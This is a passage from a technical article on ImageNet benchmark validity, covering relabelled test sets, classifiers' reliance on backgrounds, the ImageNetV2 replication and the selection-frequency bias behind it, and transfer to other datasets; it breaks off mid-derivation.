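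However, permissive scoring does not seem to give GPT-5.4 an unfair advantage. In ReImageNet, it trails EVA-02 by 13.7 points on images with one label and 13.9 on images with several. GPT-5.4 also gains little from having more right answers available. It scores 76.7 percent on images with two labels and 79.0 percent on those with six or more, perhaps because images with more labels are more cluttered. The change in scoring mostly removes a penalty for naming an object other than the recorded one.

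GPT-5.4 was especially vulnerable to that penalty because its prompt asked for the dominant object, whereas a supervised classifier learns to predict the label recorded in the dataset. Volkov and colleagues also scored models on 323 multi-label images whose prominent objects all belonged to one class. When only that class counted as correct, GPT-5.4 scored 79.6 percent and EVA-02 scored 74.3 percent. With so few images, the difference could be due to chance, but EVA-02 no longer had its usual lead.

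The way researchers question a language model affects its score about as much as relabelling does. GPT-4o scored 70.9 percent on the original labels when it described the image freely and a program matched the description to the nearest class name. It scored 75.4 percent when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 names, and 76.4 percent when the program also matched answers that were not on the list. Volkov and colleagues used free descriptions for GPT-5.4, so its score may be too low. However, two other models did better with free descriptions, and the best method for GPT-5.4 may differ from the best one for GPT-4o. Relabelling adds a similar amount to GPT-4o's score with all three methods, between 5.9 and 6.7 points.

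Annotators may also have leaned towards suggestions from models. In the final round of checking for ReImageNet, which was still under way in August 2026, those suggestions came from multimodal language models. Labels collected before such models existed are a useful control, and Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 on three earlier sets of labels. Figures are percentages, except the lead, which is in percentage points. The last column is calculated from their counts and leaves out images with no valid label.

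| Labels | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02's lead | Images whose original label the annotators replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7 | 71.3 | 19.4 | – |
| Shankar and colleagues | 96.3 | 78.2 | 18.1 | 2.3 |
| ReImageNet | 91.4 | 77.6 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| ReaL | 91.4 | 77.5 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7 | 73.9 | 10.9 | 15.3 |

EVA-02's lead shrinks as much on ReaL, from 2020, as on ReImageNet, so suggestions from language models can't be the main cause of the drop. But the lead hardly shrinks on Shankar and colleagues' labels. In general, it shrinks more when annotators replaced more of the original labels. How much of the lead is due to learned habits therefore depends on how many of those replacements were right.

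Some annotators clearly made mistakes. Kisel and colleagues' 2024 survey of ImageNet's flaws found that the earlier relabelling studies all agreed on only 33 percent of the validation set, although more than one study had checked 57 percent of it. Tsipras and colleagues used untrained workers, who confused dog breeds more than the models did, and their errors probably explain some of EVA-02's low score on those labels. Shankar and colleagues trained their labellers. If their labels are the most accurate, EVA-02's 96.3 percent suggests that mistakes in ReaL were lowering the best models' scores there, which would strengthen the case for a ceiling effect in Beyer and colleagues' slopes. However, the trained labellers may have been too willing to accept the original label.

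Expert labels would settle the matter, but they exist for very few classes. One specialist relabelled the images of four members of the weasel family and rejected the original label for 47 of the 159 images that Kisel and colleagues used. Almost all the animals labelled "black-footed ferret", for instance, are domestic ferrets. On these images, EVA-02 scored 73.6 percent with the original labels and 80.5 with the expert's, while GPT-4o scored 64.2 and 84.3. GPT-4o therefore went from 9.4 points behind to 3.8 points ahead, though a lead that small is not reliable with so few images. The labels for these four classes are unusually bad, so the shift is likely to be much smaller in most other classes.

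## Recognising objects from their surroundings

ImageNet's photographs contain clues to an object's identity that remain after the labels are corrected. Most of the pictures come from the web, where people post what they want others to see. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that this selection leaves out many unusual backgrounds, odd angles and partly hidden objects. A typical picture of a chair shows it upright in a furnished room, and a computer mouse usually lies next to a keyboard.

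A classifier can profit from these habits. Suppose that it has to choose between "camel" and "cow", that the two are equally common, and that the animal's appearance and the background are independent within each class. The odds of a camel are then

[P(appearance | camel) / P(appearance | cow)] × [P / P].

If a training set has equal numbers of camels and cows, and 50 percent of the camels but only 1 percent of the cows stand on sand (the numbers are invented), a sandy background multiplies the odds that the animal is a camel by 50. When an animal on sand is too blurred to identify, "camel" is right 50 times out of 51. Even when the animal's appearance is ten times more likely for a cow, the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of a camel. "Camel" is therefore the best guess for photographs like those in the training set. But on a farm where cows stand on sand as often as camels do, the background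 should not affect the odds, and a classifier that still multiplies them by 50 will mistake many cows for camels.

### Guessing from the background alone

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran the image counterpart of the hypothesis-only test. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images each. To remove an object, they covered the box around it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided filling the gap with a neural network, which might have learned to put an insect on a flower.

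They trained networks on these images, and on versions with the object blacked out. The networks scored about 40 to 50 percent on both background-only and ordinary test images, while random guessing would score 11 percent. A classifier would do that well if it labelled between a third and just under half of the images correctly and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives about half for the hypothesis-only models on SNLI.

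Broad classes make the task easier, since water suggests a fish but not which kind. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on 1,137 backgrounds, with all 1,000 classes to choose from. They used a neural network to fill the gaps left by the removed objects, and a person supervised each image and rejected poor results. Six representative models averaged 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced its surroundings with black, white or noise, accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 points, so models rely mainly on the object.

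### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues tested how much a model uses the background when it can also see the object, which background-only scores do not show. They cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a background that no longer indicates the object's class.

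The table shows results for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, ordered by ImageNet accuracy. Figures are percentages, except the difference, which is in percentage points.

| ImageNet accuracy | Background only | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| 77.2 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
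| 78.5 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| 80.0 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

Stronger networks were generally more accurate when shown only the background, but random backgrounds also reduced their accuracy less. From the weakest network to the strongest, accuracy rose by 15.7 points with backgrounds from the same class and by 21.5 points with random ones. The larger gain when backgrounds were unhelpful suggests that the improvement did not come mainly from better use of backgrounds.

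The narrowing difference is weaker evidence that networks learned to ignore backgrounds. The strongest network made about half as many errors as the weakest on both versions, so the difference could have shrunk because the strongest network made fewer errors of every kind.

Xiao and colleagues report that a network trained on the nine classes needed the background for 35 percent of the images, meaning that it labelled them correctly as they were but incorrectly with the object on a random background. Some of those random backgrounds suggested a wrong class, so the network may have failed more because the new background was misleading than because the original was missing. They also found that 87.5 percent of the objects could be misclassified as the background's class, but this figure comes from using the most damaging background they could find for each object.

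Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by similarity, using what ten trained classifiers had learned about them, and pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes. Accuracy fell steadily for all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. Measuring similarity by distance in WordNet gave a different curve. Accuracy also rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings.

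Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and combines information from them. It sometimes misclassified an image even though it had found the object, with many of the patches indicating the correct class. A rule that switched to the model's second choice in likely cases of this kind raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they tested the rule on the same images they had used to choose it.

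### Backgrounds that are hard for many classifiers

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others. The study used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. A "pairing" gives each kind of object a different background, so there are 8! = 40,320 pairings. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, which put, for example, trucks on the sea, cats on grass and airplanes in front of buildings. Li then tested 20 other classifiers on new photographs.

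Pasting can itself confuse a classifier, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own background. Li excluded six classifiers whose number of correct answers rose or fell by more than 8 out of 800 in this test. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3 percent correct on random pairings and 43.7 percent on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points (interval 4.2 to 8.8).

Airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 4.6 of the 6.6 points. Trucks rarely appear with the sea, but 37 percent of the airplane photographs in the source collection also show a building. An unfamiliar background is therefore a doubtful explanation for the airplane result, and buildings may instead make airplanes harder to pick out.

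The classifiers' ranking barely changed on the hardest combination of object and background. When Li averaged over all combinations, 79 of the 91 pairs of classifiers had a reliable leader. A lead counted as reversed if its whole interval on the hardest combination was below −2 points, and none met that standard. One pair's interval was entirely below zero, but that could easily happen by chance among 79. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more, so the hard backgrounds usually widened the gaps between weak and strong classifiers, much as random backgrounds did in the 2020 study. These are all ImageNet classifiers tested on pasted images, and the result may not hold for natural photographs.

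### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues avoided pasting by having Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects in their own homes. The workers followed instructions in a phone app on which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object (50 rotations) and where to hold the camera (three viewpoints). The app showed the pose with an animated box instead of a sample photograph, to avoid suggesting a particular kind of chair or teapot. The team checked 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

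On those 113 classes, six models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. People scored about 95 percent in a preliminary test with seven annotators. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, and the gap between their two scores stayed about the same. ImageNet accuracy therefore predicted the differences between models much better than it predicted a model's accuracy on ObjectNet.

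It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by accuracy separately for each class, averaged the results over classes, and found a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms. But ranking the rooms this way would create a gap even if the room made no difference. With about 41 photographs per class and room and an accuracy of 29 percent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points. For the three viewpoints, the reported gap was also 15 points, and chance could produce up to about 10 of them.

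Clutter also affects accuracy. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around each object in the 113 classes and showed the models only what was inside it. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran the same models on whole images. For bananas, it rose from 26.9 to 70.3 percent. The original test had partly measured whether a model could tell which of several objects to name. Cropping also makes the object larger, though, so removing clutter may not explain the whole gain. Even with cropping, accuracy was still substantially lower than on ImageNet.

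Newer models have closed much of the gap. HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Objectnet* lists CoCa at 82.7 percent, LiT at 82.5 and BASIC at 82.3, compared with 35.8 for NASNet-A, one of the six models in the original study. The three newer models date from 2021 and 2022 and learned from images paired with text. Label errors somewhat limit further progress. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 images in the shared classes are mislabelled.

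### Cutting objects out of ImageNet

ReImageNet has a box around every labelled object, so Volkov and colleagues could test models on the objects without most of their surroundings. They cut out 96,051 tight crops, which on average cover a third of the original image. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new labels, with the change from the full image in brackets. Gemma 4 is a multimodal language model.

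| Model | Full image | All tight crops | Largest tight crop per image | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 59.7 (−15.7) | 69.8 (−5.6) | 65.8 (−9.6) |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.0 | 71.4 (−17.6) | 82.2 (−6.8) | 78.9 (−10.1) |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3 | 63.7 (−24.6) | 79.6 (−8.7) | 76.7 (−11.6) |
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 58.0 (−33.5) | 80.6 (−10.8) | 77.8 (−13.6) |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on the tight crops and falls behind Gemma 4, which loses 15.7. In their conclusion, Volkov and colleagues attribute the supervised classifiers' losses to missing context, but elsewhere they give another likely reason. These classifiers learned from whole images, and a small object enlarged to fill the frame looks unlike anything in their training data. An image with many small objects also contributes many tight crops. When only the largest object from each image is used, EVA-02 loses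 10.8 points and is again well ahead of Gemma 4.

Volkov and colleagues checked the effect of crop size by expanding each box as far as possible without touching another labelled object. The resulting 38,628 crops cover 82 percent of the image on average. On these crops, EVA-02 loses 13.6 points and Gemma 4 loses 9.6. The difference between their losses falls from 17.8 points to 4.0, so most of EVA-02's extra loss is specific to the tight crops.

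This does not separate the effect of size from that of context, because expanding a crop restores both. The expanded crops also leave out objects with overlapping boxes, and those objects may be harder to recognise. The remaining 13.6 points may not be due to context, because the model's answer for a full image with several labels is correct if it matches any of them, while an expanded crop has only one labelled object.

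### When context is a fair cue

Context is sometimes the only way to tell what an object is. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. One person seems to be at a festival, which suggests body paint, and the other is on a beach in a bikini, which suggests sunscreen. In both pictures, the cream itself could be either. A model that ignored the surroundings would have to guess, so using them here should not count as a shortcut.

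A photograph's background can be real evidence about the object, whereas guessing from the hypothesis alone is never a fair way to do natural language inference. Whether the background is good evidence depends on where people will use the model. The usual link between beaches and sunscreen probably holds for a model that sorts holiday pictures from the web, but a model for a camera on a desert farm should not treat sand as evidence against cows.

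The strongest evidence that a model uses the background as a shortcut is an error in which the object is clear but the predicted label fits only the background. Training can reduce such errors. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, and it scored only about 15 percent from backgrounds alone. However, it became less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the background is usually a helpful clue.

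## ImageNetV2: repeating the collection of the test set

Since 2012, researchers have compared ImageNet models on the same 50,000 validation images. If they keep every change that raises the score, some of those changes will help only on these images. This is overfitting to the test set. It differs from learning an artefact, which would also be present in new images collected in the same way. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. It has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

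### Collecting the images again

Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set because researchers tune their models on it and because almost all of its images came from one source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training images came from several search engines. They searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym of each class, starting with photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. An earlier period might have had few good photographs left, or yielded near-copies of images already in the dataset. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet and so favour images that such models recognise. For classes with too few good images, they extended the period or widened the query as ImageNet's makers had done. They collected 208,145 candidates.

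Mechanical Turk workers then viewed grids of 48 images and selected those that fitted a given class, following nearly the same instructions as ImageNet's original workers. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also included a few of the old validation images, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for the old and new images.

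Recht and colleagues needed these frequencies because ImageNet's makers had not published how many votes an image needed in each class, and workers in 2018 might have judged images differently from workers in 2010. They matched the two sets class by class, sorting the old images of a class into five ranges of selection frequency and drawing ten new images in the same proportions. If 40 percent of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new ones came from that range. Selection frequencies differ a great deal between classes. Nearly all workers selected the African elephants, but many confused the class "nail", meaning the fastener, with fingernails. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old one.

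Finally, the researchers checked every new image by hand and replaced those that were wrong, unclear or unlike the old ones. In one version of the new test set, about half of the great white shark images showed statues or museum models. The check took 33 rounds and raised the accuracy of a ResNet by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop in accuracy they later found.

### Three possible causes of a lower score

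Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be all the images that the old and new collecting processes could have produced. If A is a model's accuracy, the difference between its two scores has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first part of the drop in accuracy is the adaptivity gap, the advantage a model has on the old test images because researchers tuned it on them. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from differences in how the two test sets were collected. The last is the sampling gap, which comes from the chance of drawing one set of 10,000 images rather than another. With that many images, the sampling gap is at most about one percentage point in either direction 95 percent of the time, so it cannot explain a large drop.

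Nobody can measure A(D) or A(D′) directly, so a single model's scores aren't enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Comparing many models helps, because later models build on more rounds of tuning with the same images and should therefore have larger adaptivity gaps. If so, part of each gain on the old set would not appear on the new one.

### Lower scores and slightly larger gains

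Recht and colleagues tested 67 models, and none moved more than five places in the ranking between the original test set and ImageNetV2. But the neural networks lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, which is a large drop by the standards of the field. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the best model of 2018 scored 90 percent on the new images, about the same as the 2013 competition winner had scored on the old ones.

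A straight line summarises the results for the networks well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old set therefore corresponds to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one (95 percent interval 1.07 to 1.19). The table shows the accuracy of six of the networks in percent. The last column is calculated from the two scores and explained below.

| Model | Old set | New set | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
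|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 58.8 | 12.8 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 0.35 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |

PNASNet Large, which had the highest score on the old test set, beat AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012, by 26.4 points on that set and 28.2 on the new one. If six years of competition had produced models that suited only the old images, the gain on the new set would have been smaller. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images that takes little compute to experiment with and has probably seen even more tuning. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.69 points on a new one.

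They acknowledge that their results do not rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had raised all the scores by the same amount, including AlexNet's, the gains would be unaffected and the drop would look the same. Another experiment makes this less likely. They trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the original training images for testing. Its top-five accuracy was 92.6 percent on the held-out images, 92.5 percent on the usual validation set and 84.7 percent on ImageNetV2. The validation images were therefore no easier than other old images that the network had not seen. The experiment isn't conclusive, because developers also choose settings that work well on the original training images.

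The slope above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that newer models cope better with new images. It could arise simply because the new test is harder, as a model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration shows. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

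Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The inverse of Φ converts an accuracy to the "probit" scale. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier drops by the same amount on this scale. But in percentage points, the drop is largest for classifiers that score near 50 percent and smaller for better ones, so the differences in accuracy between them are larger on the new images.

The last column of the table fits this fairly well. From VGG-16 onwards, the drop on the probit scale stays between 0.34 and 0.37 and shows no clear trend. The results look like what the same classifiers would score on a harder test, and they leave little room for an adaptivity gap that grows from one model to the next. AlexNet's drop is slightly smaller, so its distance from PNASNet Large shrinks from 0.79 on the old set to 0.74 on the new one. The extra 1.8 points of gain on the new images therefore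 come from the percentage scale.

Small choices in selecting images can make a test this much harder. Recht and colleagues made two other versions of the new set from the same candidate images, again checking every label by hand.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
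| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread is about as large as the differences among nearly all the networks that came after AlexNet. But the old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this measurement, slightly below all three new versions. If selection frequency indicates how easy an image is, networks should not have scored 12 points lower on the version that matched the old images' frequency.

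### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to the matching. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins, after flipping each coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. These fair coins match the rigged ones on the first ten flips, but they will average five heads on the next ten.

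An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and the votes of ten workers only estimate it. The old images had already passed ImageNet's filter, whereas the new candidates came straight from a Flickr search and were worse on average. If a new candidate received as many votes as an old image, its votes were therefore more likely to overstate its true selection frequency.

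Engstrom and colleagues show the size of the effect with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to s^(α−1) × (1 − s)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). Suppose that the true frequencies of the candidates follow f = Beta(α, β) and those of the old images follow g = Beta(α + 1, β), which is the same curve tilted towards higher values:

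g(s) = f(s) × s × (α + β)/α.

Now n workers judge each image and k of them select it. To give the new set the same observed frequencies as the old one, we have to accept each candidate with a probability proportional to how much more common its k is among old images than among candidates. In this model, that ratio is

P(k | old image) / P(k | candidate) = [(α + β)/α] × (k + α)/(n + α + β).

A candidate with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so we can replace k by ns to find how often such candidates enter the new set. Multiplying by f(s), the share of candidates with that frequency, gives the distribution of true frequencies in the new set:

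f(s) × [(α + β)/α] × (ns + α)/(n + α + β) = [n/(n + α + β)] × g(s) + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] × f(s).

The new set is a mixture of the distribution we wanted, g, and the unfiltered candidates, f. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The old images have a mean true frequency of 3/5 = 0.600 and the candidates 2/4 = 0.500, so the mean for the new set is

10/14 × 0.600 + 4/14 × 0.500 = 0.571.

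The observed frequencies would average 0.600 in both sets, so the shortfall would not show up in the votes used for matching. It arises because the same number of votes implies a lower expected true frequency for a candidate than for an old image. If eight of ten workers select an image, its expected true frequency is (8 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.733 if it is an old image and (8 + 2)/(10 + 4) = 0.714 if it is a candidate. Using more workers would reduce the shortfall but not remove it. With 40 workers per image, the mean true frequency of the new set would be 0.591.

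To see whether this had happened in practice, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image in ImageNetV2 and in a part of the old set. The average frequency was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, whereas the new set had originally scored slightly higher. Both figures are higher than the original ones, probably because the researchers paid workers more, accepted only those with a good record and put more good images in each grid. These changes applied equally to both sets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

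The original 2018 votes also contain signs of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per image, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 points to 14, as it should if noise is the cause. In another test that matched on five votes, the average frequency of the chosen images was 0.71 on those votes and 0.69 on the remaining ones.

They then estimated what ImageNetV2 accuracy would be if its images had the same true frequencies as the old ones. To do this, they calculated a model's accuracy on new images at each frequency and averaged these accuracies, weighting each by how common that frequency is in the old set. Treating the 40-worker frequencies as exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise in those frequencies reduced it to 4.6. The most detailed of the three methods,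 fitting smooth curves to the true frequencies, left 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5.

The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers select more images than others regardless of content, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The old images were also approved by two groups of workers, ImageNet's original ones and the recent ones, while the new images were approved only by the recent ones. Overfitting is also possible. However, after the correction, each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. So even if overfitting caused all 3.6 points, it would have raised weak and strong models' scores by similar amounts and left the gains between them almost unchanged.

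### Images with several valid labels

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* attributes much of the drop to images that contain more than one ImageNet object. It compares 315 models, including the 100 most accurate in a public collection. With the original labels, the models scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the old test set. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. Its explanation is that 48 percent of ImageNetV2's images have several valid labels, compared with 16 percent of the old set's.

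Those two percentages come from different labelling procedures, which probably explains most of the difference. The old images have the ReaL labels, for which Beyer and colleagues had people review only about half of the images. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides the labels for ImageNetV2. Two annotators examined every image, using 20 suggestions from EVA-02 for each, and five experienced annotators then revised the labels of 6,425 of the 10,000 images. People who examine more images and see more suggestions will find more valid labels.

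Shankar and colleagues labelled a sample of 1,000 images from each dataset and found several valid labels for 30.0 percent of the old images and 34.4 percent of the new ones. (It is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 they sampled.) This 4.4-point difference is too small to explain much of the drop in accuracy. If models score 15 points lower on images with several objects (Tsipras and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points), the difference would lower a model's overall score by 0.044 × 15 = 0.7 points. A 32-point difference would lower it by 4.8.

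Scoring with more generous labels on ImageNetV2 than on the old set also narrows the gap artificially, since more of the possible answers count as correct. Comparing only images with the same number of labels still leaves some of the gap. On a stricter measure, which checks whether a model's top guesses include all the valid labels, the typical model still did worse on ImageNetV2 for most label counts. Images with several objects probably explain a small part of the drop. This cause may also overlap with the one Engstrom and colleagues found, because workers may be less likely to select an image if the object they are looking for appears with others.

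### Why new images do not reveal labelling habits

ImageNetV2 is a good test for overfitting to particular images but a poor test of whether models have learned labelling habits, because Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure that creates those habits. They searched with the same class names, so a picture's label could still depend on whether the query was "sunglass" or "sunglasses". Their workers also judged one class at a time, so they could still accept a label when another class fitted the picture better. In the final check, reviewers compared the new images of each class with ten old ones and removed those that looked too different, which helped to preserve such habits. MultiNLI's mismatched test set has a similar limitation, since the same workers wrote its hypotheses.

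This can explain why gains stay steady on ImageNetV2 but shrink on the ReaL labels. Suppose, as an invented example, that model B recognises objects slightly better than model A and has also learned more of the labelling habits. Each score is the sum of a clean score and a bonus from those habits.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images, original labels | 70 + 5 = 75 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 5 |
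| New, harder images, same labelling procedure | 59 + 5 = 64 | 61 + 8 = 69 | 5 |
| Old images, better labels | 70 | 72 | 2 |

The new images lower both scores by 11 points but don't change the bonuses, so the gain stays the same. Better labels remove the bonuses, which reduces the gain from five points to two.

But the two studies also tested different models. The models Recht and colleagues tested scored at most 82.9 percent on the old set. Beyer and colleagues tested models that scored up to 88.4 percent, and found the gain of only 0.51 points of ReaL accuracy per original point among the stronger ones. Eight networks appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives gains in percentage points, with probit-scale gains in brackets, calculated from the published scores.

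| From one model to the next | Original labels | ReaL labels | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | 15.2 (0.41) | 16.1 (0.48) | 14.8 (0.37) |
| VGG-16 to NASNet-A Large | 11.0 (0.37) | 8.6 (0.35) | 13.4 (0.37) |
| NASNet-A Large to Noisy Student | 5.8 (0.26) | 3.0 (0.16) | – |

The accuracy gain from VGG-16 to NASNet-A Large, in percentage points, is smaller on the ReaL labels than on the original test and larger on ImageNetV2. On the probit scale, however, the three gains are nearly equal. Most of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because ReaL is easier than the original test, which leaves less room for gains, and ImageNetV2 is harder. This comparison provides little evidence that learned labelling habits account for these networks' gains.

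The gain from the step to Noisy Student, however, falls from 0.26 to 0.16 on the probit scale when the labels change, so the easier test does not explain all of the shrinkage. Mistakes in the ReaL labels could explain some of the rest, but learned habits are also a plausible cause. The 2019 study of ImageNetV2 included no model this strong, so it neither contradicts the finding about the strongest models nor shows what would have happened to their gains on new images.

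The 315 models in the later comparison partly fill this gap. Many are stronger than any model available in 2019, yet none lost more than about 14 points on ImageNetV2 with its original labels, the same maximum as before. Overfitting to the old images therefore does not seem to have become a serious problem since then. But we would expect this result, too, whether or not the newer models had learned more labelling habits.

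A better test for those labelling habits is to put new labels on the new images. Anzaku and colleagues tested 57 strong models this way and found that each extra point on the original labels went with about 0.58 points on the new ones. This is close to the 0.51 for strong models on the old images, as expected if the habits carry over to ImageNetV2. But the new labels also make the test easier. If they raised a typical score from 80 to 90 percent, each extra point on the original labels would correspond to only about 0.63 points on the new ones, even for models that had learned no labelling habits. The slope of 0.58 is therefore weaker evidence for learned habits than the smaller gain of Noisy Student on the ReaL labels.

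## Does a better ImageNet score mean better results on other image tasks?

ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's own collection process, so we can learn little from it about datasets built in other ways. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a car above the rest, was 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Each test dataset counted equally in both averages, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. Torralba and Efros also trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 datasets an image came from, and it was right 39 percent of the time, against 8 percent by chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*,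 repeated this with a modern network and three far larger web collections, and the network was right 84.7 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. With six collections, including ImageNet, it was right 69.2 percent of the time. When they instead created the datasets by drawing images at random from a single collection, the network couldn't tell them apart in new images.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how researchers now use this test on data ranging from licence plates to brain scans. But neither the car test nor the naming test compared the gains between object classifiers.

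Whether an ImageNet gain carries over depends on what people reuse. Retesting means running the finished model on new images of classes it was trained on, so it keeps everything it learned from ImageNet, including any artefacts. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network on a new task with its own classes. Retraining means reusing only the method and starting from random weights on a new dataset, so nothing learned from ImageNet's images remains.

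### Retesting a finished model

Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets. They tested each model on images from the same source as its training images and on images from a different source. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a probit scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the different-source images that the line accounts for.

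| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
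| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines can arise. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and that the inputs for each class form a round cloud in d dimensions with centre yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the centre moves to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The classifier's new accuracy is

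Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ) ).

Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

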